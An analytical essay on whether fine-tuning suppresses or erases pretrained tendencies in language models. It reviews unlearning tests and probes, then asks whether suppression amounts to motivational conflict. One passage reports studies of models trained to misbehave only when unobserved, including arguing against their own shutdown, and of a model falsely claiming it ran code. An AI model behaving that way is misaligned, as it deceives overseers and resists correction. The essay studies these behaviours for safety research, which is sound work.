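A dictionary can show which features exist but not whether they drive behaviour. Minder and colleagues tested this for features that chat training seemed to add. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK entries with the highest Δ and added their tuned vectors to the base model's activations, one half of the entries at a time. They then ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how much the output differed from the chat model's own. Over the first few tokens of a reply, adding the half with the highest Δ reduced the difference by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, ranking entries by Δ did not identify the ones that mattered.

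Even the full crosscoder leaves much of the difference unexplained. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) found in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that the crosscoder's reconstruction of the difference between the models closed about 60% of the gap, but the part it failed to reconstruct also closed about 60%. An autoencoder trained directly on the difference closed 88%. A feature that matters for insults could therefore be missing from the crosscoder's dictionary.

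Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether the features reflect real differences in computation or more superficial differences in representation. A researcher studying an insult feature found only in the base model could begin by ablating it there. If the base model still insults people as often, losing the feature can't explain why the tuned model stopped. If the insults stop, the feature helped produce them, and the researcher can trace whether it disappeared because of changes to the weights that write it or to earlier layers.

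## Checking the tests on models whose inner state is known

Researchers can't check the results of these tests on a real tuned model, because nobody knows whether fine-tuning suppressed the tendency or overwrote it. One solution is to build models in a known state and see which tests identify it. Kaleem (2026) did this for facts in *Compared to What?*, using two small language models.

### Taught, never taught and suppressed

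Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each a city of birth from a list of 12, including Paris, Cairo and Oslo. Each city's name is a single token, so the model's answer, a probe and the logit lens can all be compared on the same word. The taught model learns the birthplaces of 108 people, 48 of whom it should later forget. No model learns about the other 48 people, who serve as controls.

The taught model is either GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters, 12 layers) or Qwen3-0.6B-Base (596 million, 28 layers), fine-tuned until it names each person's city correctly almost every time. The never-taught model starts from the same base model and gets the same training, except that the data leaves out the 48 people to be forgotten. It names their cities correctly 2% to 6% of the time, no better than guessing.

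Kaleem made the suppressed models by applying the unlearning method NPO to the taught model and updating only the top layers. These were the last layer or the last three in GPT-2, and the last layer or the last seven in Qwen3. Each layer's input comes only from the layers below it, so the frozen layers produce exactly the same residual stream as in the taught model on every prompt. Any information about someone's birthplace in that stream is therefore still there, even if the model's answers have changed.

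Freezing the layers guarantees that they lost nothing, but not that they ever held the birthplace. If the taught model looked up the city only in its last layer, training that layer could have destroyed the fact. This is unlikely, because the logit lens shows the city well before the trained layers. But the lens is one of the tests Kaleem wanted to check, and any test that reads only frozen layers must give the same result as it did on the taught model. Relearning and probes on the last layer are more independent checks.

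With the lens, the city is readable in the frozen layers and disappears in the trained ones. Layers can only add to the stream, so the trained layers are probably suppressing the city by adding something that counteracts it, as in the inhibited toy model.

Unlearning can also damage a model so badly that it seems to have forgotten. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), which tested image classifiers, a method called UNSIR lowered a probe's accuracy on the forgotten class to 54.2%, close to a retrained network's, but accuracy on the other classes fell to 23.9%. Kaleem therefore compared models at the first checkpoint where accuracy on the forgotten people was at most 15%, accuracy on the others was at least 80% of the taught model's, and perplexity had risen by at most 20%. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary sentences.

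The suppressed models met these conditions easily, but models trained with methods that could change more of the network had difficulty meeting them. In GPT-2, only two NPO runs qualified. In Qwen3, Kaleem had to raise the perplexity limit to 35% to include all three NPO runs, and RMU only just qualified after extra training. Gradient difference (GradDiff) qualified in neither model.

### Which tests tell suppressed from never taught

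Kaleem scored each test by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen forgotten person's score in the model under test is higher than another randomly chosen forgotten person's score in the never-taught model, with ties counting as half. If two people score 3 and 5 in the suppressed model and 1 and 4 in the never-taught one, the suppressed model's score is higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 means that the test can't tell the models apart, while values near 0 and near 1 both mean that it separates them well.

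The models' answers gave values of 0.52 to 0.55 with the training wording and 0.51 to 0.58 with paraphrased questions. The first result is partly due to Kaleem's selection of checkpoints that rarely gave the right city. The paraphrase results are better evidence that a suppressed model's answers can look like those of a model that never learned the right city.

The internal tests did separate the two, with values from 0.65 to 1.00. The table also includes the models unlearned with NPO and RMU without Kaleem's restriction to the top layers.

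| Test | Suppressed, GPT-2 | Suppressed, Qwen3 | NPO, GPT-2 | NPO, Qwen3 | RMU, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.81–0.89 | 0.83–0.88 | 0.52–0.61 (all probed layers) | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, peak in the middle layers | 0.98–1.00 | 0.88–0.99 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Gain from relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.65–0.80 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

To measure relearning, Kaleem fine-tuned each model on half of the forgotten people and measured how much its accuracy improved on the other half, so the retraining data didn't contain the tested answers. Kaleem compared this improvement with the improvement from training on people the model had never learned about.

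Two more never-taught models, trained from different random seeds, scored between 0.44 and 0.56 when compared with the first on the probes and the peak of the lens, so the high values in those rows are not just noise between runs. Kaleem tested relearning on only one never-taught model, so the bottom row has no baseline for noise between runs.

One internal test, the drift ratio, failed. An earlier version of the study counted a change as specific to the forgotten facts if activations for the forgotten people moved at least 1.5 times as far from their values in the taught model as activations for the controls did. Kaleem tried this test on LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear probe could read. In GPT-2, LEACE scored only 1.08 to 1.40, so a known removal failed the test. In Qwen3, a suppressed model passed at its last layer with a ratio of 1.60, although the 27 layers below were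 unchanged. The ratio measures how far activations moved, which need not reflect how much information they lost.

### When probes and relearning disagree

Kaleem concludes that the tests give opposite verdicts on NPO and RMU, because probes find no more in these models than in the never-taught one, yet the models relearn much faster. The conclusion relies on a second scale,

position = (model − never taught) / (taught − never taught)

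which is 0 for a model that matches the never-taught one and 1 for a model that matches the taught one. For NPO in Qwen3, the position was 0.01 to 0.11 with probes at layer 21 and 0.70 to 0.84 with relearning. For RMU, it was 0.00 and 3.2.

The disagreement over NPO is much smaller in the AUROCs. In Qwen3, the last-layer probe gives 0.57 to 0.62 and relearning gives 0.58 to 0.61, so neither test separates NPO from the never-taught model very well. The position can exaggerate a small difference when the taught and never-taught models are close together, and Kaleem warns that they sometimes are for relearning. In GPT-2, relearning separates one of the two NPO runs somewhat better than the probes do.

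The results for RMU clearly disagree, 0.50 against 0.82, but the probes may have been applied to the wrong layers. Kaleem's version of RMU trained only the MLPs in layers 18 to 20, counting from 0, and the reported probes read layer 21 and the last layer. Below layer 18, the residual stream is identical to the taught model's, just as in the suppressed models. The logit lens shows a partial trace of the facts in the middle layers. The facts may therefore be hidden in unchanged layers in Kaleem's RMU model too, which would explain why it relearns them so easily.

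NPO is therefore the better candidate for a state the toy models don't include, in which a model has no readable trace of what it was taught but relearns it quickly. Kaleem suggests that relearning may be fast because the weights are still close to those of the taught model, even though the residual stream no longer carries a linear signal. Alternatively, the signal may remain in a form that probes miss. The Unlearning Depth Score could test for this because it patches activations into a model that can still use them, but Kaleem didn't include it.

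Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, 2026) found support for the idea about weights in networks small enough to read directly. Their two-layer networks detect whether an input satisfies any of several clauses, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". The first layer's weights show which clause each neuron detects. They made the networks forget one clause and measured how far its encoding had turned, on a scale from 0 (same direction) to 1 (right angle). Then they retrained the networks for up to 60 passes through the data.

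| Method | Change in the encoding | Passes to recover, trained on the forgotten clause | On all clauses | On the other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (raises the error on the clause) | 0.000–0.002 | 7 | 9 | 37, and 54% never recovered |
| Task vector (subtracts the weight change that strengthens the clause) | 0.004–0.017 | 10 | 10 | 14, and 17% never recovered |
| Distillation (a second network copies the first, without the clause) | 0.99–1.01 | 17 | never recovered | never recovered |

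Where the old encoding was nearly intact, even training on unrelated clauses often brought back the forgotten clause. In the networks unlearned with task vectors, retraining moved the weights back almost exactly the way they had come. The distilled network, which had a new encoding, still learned the clause in 17 passes when trained on it alone. Unrelated training therefore distinguished the two states more clearly than training on the forgotten clause did. But the measure of change ignores length, so it would not detect an encoding that had shrunk without changing direction.

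### Answers less likely than a never-taught model would make them

Another of Kaleem's tests needs only the model's output probabilities. In GPT-2, the never-taught model gives the right city an average log-probability of −9.0 nats. An even guess among the 12 cities would give about −2.5, so this model is often confidently wrong. The suppressed models score much lower, averaging −46 and −28, and the NPO models average −33 and −36. In Qwen3, the never-taught model averages −11.4 and the suppressed ones about −70. NPO is 23 to 46 nats below the never-taught model, and RMU is 8 nats below, a factor of about 3,000 in probability.

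This is over-suppression, in which training makes an answer much less likely than it would be if the model had never learned it. Some of the drop is general damage, since NPO also lowered the log-probability of the right city by 10 to 17 nats for the controls. But it fell further for the forgotten people in every unlearned model, with AUROCs between 0.10 and 0.17. This was the only test that flagged all of these models.

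Over-suppression shows that training pushed against an answer, but not that the component that originally produced it survived. In the overwritten toy model, fine-tuning could have changed the neuron's value per unit from 2 to −3 instead of to 0. The margin would then be −6 − 1 = −7 and the insult's probability 0.0009, far below the 0.27 of a model whose neuron contributes nothing. If the neuron instead kept its original value and an inhibitor subtracted 10, the margin would be the same, 4 − 10 − 1 = −7.

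NPO may have made cities in general less likely for these people, rather than only the correct city. If it had affected only the correct city, a probe on the last layer should have been able to identify which city was unusually unlikely, since the final scores come almost directly from that layer. But the probes did little better than on the never-taught model.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, also found over-suppression, using models retrained without the forgotten facts as references. They trained nine small models on four made-up facts to forget and four to keep, with five seeds each, for 45 cases. Gradient ascent and NPO raised the loss on the forgotten facts far beyond the retrained model's. On new wordings, however, many models that looked adequate on the training wordings had a loss averaging 2.82 nats below the level of a model never trained on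 the facts. This indicates too little suppression, since the models retained some trace of the facts and the answers were still too likely, although Kaleem cites the figure as another instance of over-suppression.

Yang and Yeung also built models in known states to check their test. The test measures how much a model's loss has risen above the base model's, both on forgotten facts and on facts that no model ever learned. It rejects the model if the loss has risen less on the forgotten facts. It rejected the taught model in all 45 cases and accepted the retrained one in 44.

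They then made an artificial inhibitor by taking the taught model and subtracting 10 from the scores of the forgotten answers, changing nothing else. Because the test checks only whether answers are too likely, it accepted this model in 28 cases. Adding a comparison with the retrained model caught most of these. But in 12 of the 45 cases, the subtraction happened to put the answers near their level in a model never taught them, and the altered model passed every check on its outputs.

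Another construction resembles a bypass. It sends prompts that name a forgotten subject to the base model and all others to the taught model, so the facts survive in the taught model but those prompts never reach it. This construction failed the test in 35 cases and passed in the other ten. It failed because the base model's answers hadn't drifted at all, while the taught model's had.

### Known tendencies

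These experiments all concern facts. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) study something closer to a pretrained tendency. They pretrained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand in several equivalent ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of these expansions. The omitted expansions' share of the models' output soon fell from about 50% to almost zero.

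Yet the models still represented a deleted expansion in the prompt much as they did its permitted equivalents, and could use it to predict what came next. They began to lose this ability only after orders of magnitude more training. The time until the output changed was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time until the representations changed was inversely proportional to its square. Luo and colleagues attribute the slow change to accumulated noise in the weight updates, and report a similar delay in a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

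A tendency that is suppressed early in fine-tuning could therefore be overwritten if training continues long enough. But the experiment tracks whether the models can still interpret the deleted expansions, which doesn't show that the mechanism that wrote them is intact, just as a polite model's ability to recognise insults doesn't show that it can still write them.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested relearning directly on tendencies. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One version failed to warn users of obvious dangers, and another argued against its own shutdown. Each had a control that was trained on the same prompts but learned to behave well in every case.

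Ten kinds of attack prompt drew out the bad behaviour about equally often from the trained models and their controls. Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned both on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, without the trigger, updating only a random fraction of the weights. For most behaviours, updating 3% to 10% separated the pairs best, because the models with the hidden behaviour learned to show it everywhere and the controls lagged behind. Neither model learned the behaviour when too few weights were updated, but both did when too many were, so a relearning test can miss a hidden tendency because the retraining is too powerful.

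The method also worked on a tendency that nobody had deliberately installed. An earlier search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code that it hadn't run, but none that make it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When only 5% of the trainable weights were updated, the model's score for false claims was 64% of its score when all of them were updated. For the other two behaviours, the figure was 0%. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method gives false positives or false negatives, and they don't report any probe results. Their five test models still show the behaviour in response to its trigger, so later fine-tuning hasn't removed the tendency from any of them.

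There is little evidence from model internals about tendencies with a known history. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and retrained it on health data. A "toxic persona" feature weakened but stayed above its original level, which suggests that some of the change remained. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found no stable internal signature of such misalignment. It also found that an apparently instant return to good behaviour was largely due to differences in answer length between the training sets.

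### The pattern to expect in each state

The pattern in the table below is inferred from the toy models and these experiments. Nobody has tested the whole pattern on models in all of these states.

| Test | Inhibited | Bypassed | Outcompeted | Overwritten | No readable trace, fast relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer's activation | normal | low | normal | normal, or low if its keys changed | probes find nothing |
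| Old output in the logit lens | rises, then falls | never rises | rises and stays, but the rival rises more | never rises | never rises, or falls below the never-taught level |
| Old output's probability, compared with a never-taught model | much lower if the inhibitor is strong | similar | can be similar, but still above unrelated words | similar, or much lower if training reversed the producer's effect | much lower |
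| Disabling the component that opposes it | restores it | no effect | restores it only if the component drives the rival | no effect | untested |
| Patching in the producer's base activation | no effect | restores it | no effect | no effect, or restores it if only the keys changed | untested |
| Resetting everything outside the producer to base weights | restores it | restores it | restores it | does not restore it | untested |
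| Relearning, compared with a never-taught model | faster | usually faster, but slow if training can't reach the silent producer | faster | faster if part of the producer survives | faster |

Kaleem's results bear mainly on the inhibited column and, more weakly, on the last one. None of the language models in that study had learned the facts and then verifiably lost them, so the study shows that the tests can distinguish suppressed facts from facts that were never taught, but not whether they can distinguish suppressed facts from overwritten ones. The study also covers only one kind of suppression, in which trained top layers block facts stored in the layers below.

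The study is a single-author preprint that covers only two small models and one-word facts. Kaleem also reports that a padding error in an unpublished version made a model that knew every fact appear to know only 38% of the facts to be forgotten.

Facts added by fine-tuning may also be a poor guide to what a model learned in pretraining. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) trained a probe on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to detect text memorised in pretraining, then applied it to a string added later by fine-tuning. The probe scored 0.500 at every depth except one, where it scored 0.521. A test that works on Kaleem's birthplaces could therefore fail on a habit of insulting people that a model picked up from web text.

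## Does suppression amount to motivational conflict?

In the models that Kaleem suppressed, the lower layers still carry the name of a city, and the trained layers above counteract it. The tests can show that one part of a network works against another, but they don't establish that the model wants to name the city and is stopping itself. A spring that pulls a door shut also works against a doorstop, though neither wants anything. Whether suppression is also a conflict of motives depends on what counts as a motive and on what it takes for two motives to conflict.

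### What a conflict of motives requires

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. A person can desire something without acting on the desire, as when someone craves a mango but can't face going to the shops.

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), as summarised in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, describes two addicts with conflicting desires. The unwilling addict wants to take a drug and also wants not to take it, and she wants the second desire to prevail. The wanton addict has the same two desires but no preference about which prevails. Frankfurt thought that being a person requires such preferences about one's own will, and notes from Pomona College list all non-human animals and young children among his wantons.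 Since the wanton addict is also in conflict, a conflict of desires doesn't require preferences about one's own will.

The encyclopedia entry *Miller, Neal Elgar* describes the psychologist Neal Miller's experiments on conflict in rats. Hungry rats learned to run down a short alley for food and then received an electric shock at the goal. On later trials they ran part of the way and stopped, and they stopped further away if the shock had been stronger. In 1944 Miller explained this by proposing that the tendencies to approach and to avoid the goal both grow as the rat gets nearer, but avoidance grows faster. The rat therefore approaches until the two are equally strong. Suppose that at distance d from the food, approach has strength 10 − d and avoidance has strength 14 − 2d. They are equal at d = 4, so the rat stops there. If a stronger shock raises avoidance to 16 − 2d, the rat stops at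 d = 6.

Taken together, these accounts suggest five conditions for motivational conflict:

1. There are two states, each of which moves the system to act.
2. Both are active on the same occasion.
3. The system cannot act on both.
4. Their relative strength settles what the system does.
5. Both belong to one agent.

A desire can be active without determining what someone does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes occurrent desires, which are playing some role in a person's mind at the moment, from standing desires, which are not. Ben may want new skates for months, though the desire has no effect most of the time. But the desire to stay in bed is occurrent even in someone who is already making breakfast, because it fills their thoughts and may still be acting on whatever produces their movements. A producer that activates but is then overridden is similar to this second kind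 of desire.

Strength is harder to define. Usually, one desire is considered stronger than another if the agent is disposed to act on it when all else is equal and the agent believes it can satisfy either desire but not both. However, a parent may do less for a child when sleepy without wanting the child's welfare any less. Similarly, if a neuron adds 4 to an obscenity's score on one prompt and 1 on another, its effect has changed, but this doesn't by itself show that the tendency is weaker.

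Requiring that the conflicting desires belong to one agent rules out cases like two people fighting over a thermostat, where neither person is internally conflicted. It also raises the question of what makes a desire someone's own. Scanlon mentions two possible answers: the agent has the right kind of control over the desire, or the desire plays a certain role in the agent's life and among her other desires. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would see her craving as external to herself. If that meant the craving was not hers, her struggle would be less like an inner conflict and more like a conflict with something outside her.

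### Theories that ask for more

Some philosophers think desire is essentially a matter of feeling. Galen Strawson holds that desires require consciousness and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely linked to them. Carolyn Morillo identifies desires with episodes of pleasure, which she takes to be releases of dopamine in the brain. On either view, a conflict over whether to insult someone would involve felt tension between pleasure at the thought of doing it and pleasure at the thought of refraining. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, holds that pleasure and displeasure are involved in nearly all decision making, but he separates affective desires from goals, so goals could presumably conflict without any feeling. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes an account that defines desire by how it combines with belief to produce action, not by any particular feeling.

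The tests for suppression don't measure feelings, and asking the model is a poor substitute. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) has models rate their motivation before and after a task and compares the ratings with their choices, effort and performance, because it isn't obvious that a model can describe its own motivational state. A model trained on human writing could fluently describe an inner struggle whether or not it had one.

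Other philosophers tie desire to value. Socrates may have held that to want something is to think it good. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie say instead that the thing must appear good, and T. M. Scanlon treats motivating desires as judgements about what we have reason to do. On these views, a model in conflict over an insult would have to represent something good about insulting the user and something good about not doing so. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that rats seem to want to get away from cats but don't seem to represent anything as good. If conflict required a judgement of value, Miller's rats would not have been in conflict, which is a strong reason to leave that requirement off the list.

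Weakness of will does require such a judgement, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes on the subject define it as action against the agent's better judgement. The Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will* explains why this is puzzling. On a natural theory, someone who judges A better than B, and believes she is free to do A, will try A if she tries either. Yet people seem to make that judgement and then try B. The encyclopedia entry *Weakness of the Will* describes the opposite capacity, self-control, as reliably doing what one believes best when tempted to do otherwise. A successful inhibitor might look like self-control and a successful jailbreak like weakness of will, but only if the inhibitor carries a judgement about what is best.

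*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) looked for something like weakness of will in a language model, OLMo-3. In scenarios that the researchers had selected partly by how the model acted in them, it took the action it had judged wrong about 19% of the time, compared with 58% when an operator explicitly ordered it to. The 19% rate was only 10 percentage points higher than in the same scenarios without the temptation, and the interval from the study's main statistical method reached down to zero. The model had also deliberated before judging but acted immediately. Even with nothing at stake, it leaned further towards the wrong option when it acted immediately than when it judged after deliberating. Part of the gap between judgement and action may therefore come from answering quickly, rather than from a motive overpowering the model's judgement.

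*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) discusses a related failing, in which someone believes something while judging that the evidence doesn't support it. A model may state a conclusion and then, when asked about its evidence, say that its analysis doesn't justify that conclusion. The paper says we have no grounds for attributing the failing to the model if it does this only because it received two different prompts. The same applies to conflicts of motive, since a model that insults people in one conversation and condemns insults in another may never have both motives active at once.

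In *Desire*, Schroeder (2006) defends a third kind of theory, alongside those based on action and pleasure, on which to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. In people, he identifies desires with the dopamine-releasing reward system, and he regards their usual effects on action and feeling as contingent. If a tuned model's inhibitor grew out of reinforcement learning, it is a product of reward-based learning, whereas a desire would have to drive such learning. The reward drove that learning, but it came from outside the language model and plays no part once training ends. So neither the producer nor the inhibitor would be a desire, even if they strongly opposed each other. A model might still qualify if it represented some outcome as rewarding and used that to adjust its behaviour within a conversation, but the tests for suppression don't cover this.

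### Which kinds of suppression qualify

The table applies the three conditions that researchers can check inside a network. For now, it leaves out whether the opposing states move the model to act in the relevant sense and whether they belong to one agent.

| State | Active on the same occasion? | Impossible to act on both? | Does relative strength settle the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibited | yes | yes | yes, unless the inhibitor grows with the producer |
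| Outcompeted | yes | yes, if the rival excludes the insult from the whole reply | yes |
| Bypassed | no, the producer is silent | does not arise | no |
| Overwritten | no, the old producer no longer exists as such | does not arise | no |
| Wrapped capability | yes | no, the new answer depends on the old one | no |

If the inhibitor is constant, a stronger push from the producer can tip the toy model towards the insult, just as a hungrier rat in Miller's alley would get closer to the food. If approach were 12 − d and avoidance were 14 − 2d, the rat would stop at d = 2 instead of 4.

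An inhibitor that grows with the producer cancels any increase that provocation causes in the producer's output. No amount of provocation would let the insult through, so the inhibitor works more like a lock than an opposing motive. The insult would get through only if the inhibitor itself changed, for example if a prompt reduced how much it subtracts per unit of the producer's output.

Models often choose the next token at random according to its probability, so the relative strength of two tendencies usually determines only how likely each is to appear in the output. After fine-tuning, the toy model still writes the obscenity 27% of the time. This randomness need not rule out conflict, since a person who is torn may also choose differently on different days.

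When a rival outcompetes the insult, each component promotes a different output, as when an animal has to choose between two attractive goals. Only one token can come next, but a reply contains many tokens, so the model could write "work" after "You are such a piece of" and still insult the user in the next sentence. The two outputs therefore exclude each other only if the rival keeps the insult out of the whole reply.

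A bypassed tendency is at most like a standing desire. Some philosophers count only occurrent desires as real and treat standing ones as dispositions to generate desires. If a jailbreak activates the bypassed mechanism by another route, a conflict could begin on that prompt, but there is none on prompts where the mechanism stays inactive. If a tendency has been overwritten, nothing remains to conflict with the new behaviour, even if a neuron still responds to hostile text. A model that counts the "a"s and then adds one isn't resisting its old count, because it uses that count to produce its new answer.

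Real models can fall between these cases, as the mixed results on toxicity suggest. The evidence sometimes can't distinguish an inhibitor from a stronger rival, as with the alignment veto, but this matters little here because either could pass all three checks.

However, a model can pass these tests without having conflicting motives. When it completes "The Louvre is in", some components may raise the score of "Paris" and others the score of "France". Both sets of components are active, but only one word can come next, usually the one with the higher score. Nobody would call this a conflict of motives. Ahmad and colleagues found components that counteract a signal in base models too, so such opposition may be a routine part of how networks compute. Establishing a motivational conflict therefore also requires showing that the opposing states are motives and identifying whose they are.

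Whether a thing can mask its own disposition from within is disputed, and the answer bears on whether the network itself has both of the opposed dispositions. If it can't, the opposition is only between the network's parts. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* similarly distinguishes conflict in the agent as such from conflict in the relation between its components. Someone who accepts masks from within can say that the network itself has both dispositions, but that doesn't make the dispositions motives.

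### Brakes and habits

The most serious objection is that the mechanism that produces a behavior and the one that inhibits it may oppose each other without either being a motive. For example, signals from the brain damp the knee-jerk reflex, which can become stronger when an injury cuts those signals off. The reflex and the damping are both active, and their relative strength determines how far the leg moves, but neither involves a desire to move the leg or keep it still.

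The simple action-based theory of desire wrongly counts some dispositions as desires. A woman who tends to stutter is disposed to act so as to stutter, but she doesn't desire to. Many philosophers therefore prefer a more demanding version, in which someone who desires an outcome is disposed to take whatever actions they believe are likely to bring it about. Someone who desires a mango might go to the fridge, go to the shop or ask a friend, but the woman isn't disposed to look for ways to stutter.

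The toy model supports the objection, since its neuron only adds 2 per unit of activation whenever the input matches its key. But no single brain cell is a desire either, so the question is whether the producer or the inhibitor as a whole adapts its means to an end and responds to reasons.

To test for adaptation, a researcher could stop the model from choosing any of its usual obscenities. If the model only has a habit of writing those words, it would write the next most likely word, which might be "work". If it has a desire to insult, it should find another way to do so. But a language model has learned many insults, so a substitute could simply be its next habit. A more unusual restriction would be a better test, such as requiring every reply to consist of questions about gardening. If the replies are still insulting, the researcher can disable the producer of the original obscenities.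 If the replies then become friendly, that producer was driving both the obscenities and the new insults.

We can apply the same test to an inhibitor. A component that only lowers the scores of listed obscene words will miss an insult spelled out by the first letters of each line. A component that works towards politeness should suppress that insult too. It might even steer the conversation away from a provocation before any insult becomes likely, when a component that only inhibits would have nothing to act on yet.

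Whether the inhibitor responds to reasons is a separate question. Translating a witness statement may be a good reason for a model to write an obscenity, but an angry user's mere mention of a court is not. If the inhibitor relaxes in both cases, it is responding to a cue rather than a reason. A researcher can test this by changing the wording while keeping the reason the same, then changing the reason while keeping most of the wording.

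The "known answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku may be inhibitors that respond to a cue, since Andrej Karpathy's familiar name apparently activated some of them when the model didn't know the answer. One such error is weak evidence of a reflex, because people also act on false beliefs. The features would look much more like a reflex if they consistently responded to familiar names, regardless of what the model knew.

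A tendency can also be sensitive to information without being a desire. Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, and whose nerves then dispose him to serve that way. His behaviour fits the belief, but he doesn't desire to double fault. Similarly, telling a model not to insult anyone might make an insult more likely just by bringing the idea up, even if the model isn't pursuing one.

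One response to Stampe's case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, is that desires have the function of producing actions, whereas the player's belief doesn't have the function of causing double faults. This theory gives different results for the inhibitor and the producer in a tuned model. Fine-tuning favoured the inhibitor because it made insults rarer, so its function is plausibly to prevent insults. Pretraining favoured the producer because it helped to predict text, so its function seems to be to predict what an angry writer would say next, not to insult the user. But having the function of stopping something isn't enough to make the inhibitor a desire, since a bicycle brake has that kind of function too.

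In people, too, a habit can exist without a desire, and a desire without a habit. Greenspan, who used to smoke, recalls that her only conflict about being a smoker was over the habit of smoking, which had ill effects. She would have been content to give up the habit and keep the desire if that had been just as easy. A model's tendency to write insults could be a habit with no desire behind it.

The evidence on reasons mostly favours the objection. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue that if language models think at all, they probably do so only by association and not rationally. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière (2025) says that fine-tuning on preferences reinforces shallow dispositions, much like the moral rules of thumb that people apply without reflection. A prompt can activate two conflicting dispositions, for example by making a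 harmful request look like a chance to be helpful. Millière says that a regular language model does not then deliberate to resolve the conflict, so an attacker can influence which disposition prevails by using an unfamiliar prompt. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) likewise found that shifting a model's stated judgement about an action only weakly changed its preference for that action.

Millière's claim concerns regular models, but many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. That chain could weigh the reasons for and against an insult, although the written reasoning doesn't necessarily determine the answer. Neither Millière nor *Says Block, Still Acts* identifies a pretrained producer and the inhibitor that suppresses it. Someone would have to run both tests on such a pair before concluding that the producer is only a habit and the inhibitor only a brake.

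### One policy, two factors

Another objection is that a tuned model has only one policy, meaning one function that assigns a probability to each possible answer. The base model's policy is not running alongside it, so the tuned model's policy has nothing to conflict with.

The mathematics of fine-tuning might seem to show otherwise. For the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the average of r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], the best possible policy is

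π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Putting this into the quantity to maximise turns it into

β log Z − β log( π / π* )

The first term does not depend on π. The average of log(π/π*) over π's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. The total is therefore highest when π equals π*.

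Suppose that on some prompt the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.8 and answer B a probability of 0.2, and that the reward for B is higher by 1. If β is 0.5, the reward multiplies B's weight by exp(1/0.5) ≈ 7.39 relative to A's, and the probability of B becomes

0.2 × 7.39 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 7.39) ≈ 0.65

If β is 0.1, the penalty for drifting is weaker. The multiplier is then exp(10) ≈ 22,000, and the probability of B is over 0.999.

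Taking logarithms makes the result look like a struggle. With β at 0.5, the log-odds of B are

log(0.2/0.8) + 1/0.5 ≈ −1.39 + 2 = +0.61

In the formula, pretraining contributes 1.39 towards A and the reward contributes 2 towards B, like two opposing forces. But the formula only gives the probabilities that the best policy assigns, and doesn't describe how a network computes them.

Two networks could both give B a probability of 0.65. In the first, an early component contributes −1.39 to the log-odds of B, as it did in the reference model, and a later component adds 2. In the second, fine-tuning has changed the early component so that it contributes +0.61 by itself. Removing the later component from the first network returns the probability of B to 0.2. The second network has no later component of this kind, and its old preference for A no longer exists anywhere. Both networks fit the formula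 equally well, but only the first contains two opposing mechanisms when it runs.

The same policy can also result from a quite different combination of reference model and reward. If the reference model had assigned A and B probabilities of 0.5 each, a reward advantage of about 0.31 for B at the same β would also have given B a probability of 0.65, with no initial preference for A to overcome. So the final probabilities can't show whether fine-tuning had to overcome an initial preference, let alone whether any opposition continues.

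This defeats any argument that infers a conflict directly from the formula, but it doesn't show that there is no conflict. A person who can't decide between two jobs also has a single pattern of choices. Decision theorists can work out the strength of a minimally rational person's preferences from enough comparisons between pairs of options, but the result doesn't show whether the person hesitated. Similarly, the first network in the example has a single policy, even though two of its components push against each other each time it answers the prompt. A researcher has to examine the two networks' internals to tell them apart.

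### Do language models have desires at all?

If language models can't have motives, even a flexible producer would not be a motive. Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They start from the everyday observation that it answers questions and makes suggestions. They reason that answering a question requires beliefs and intentions, which in turn require other mental states, so our grounds for saying that ChatGPT answers questions are also grounds for attributing all of these states to it. A sceptic can reply that ChatGPT answers questions only in the sense that a search engine does, which doesn't require beliefs or intentions.

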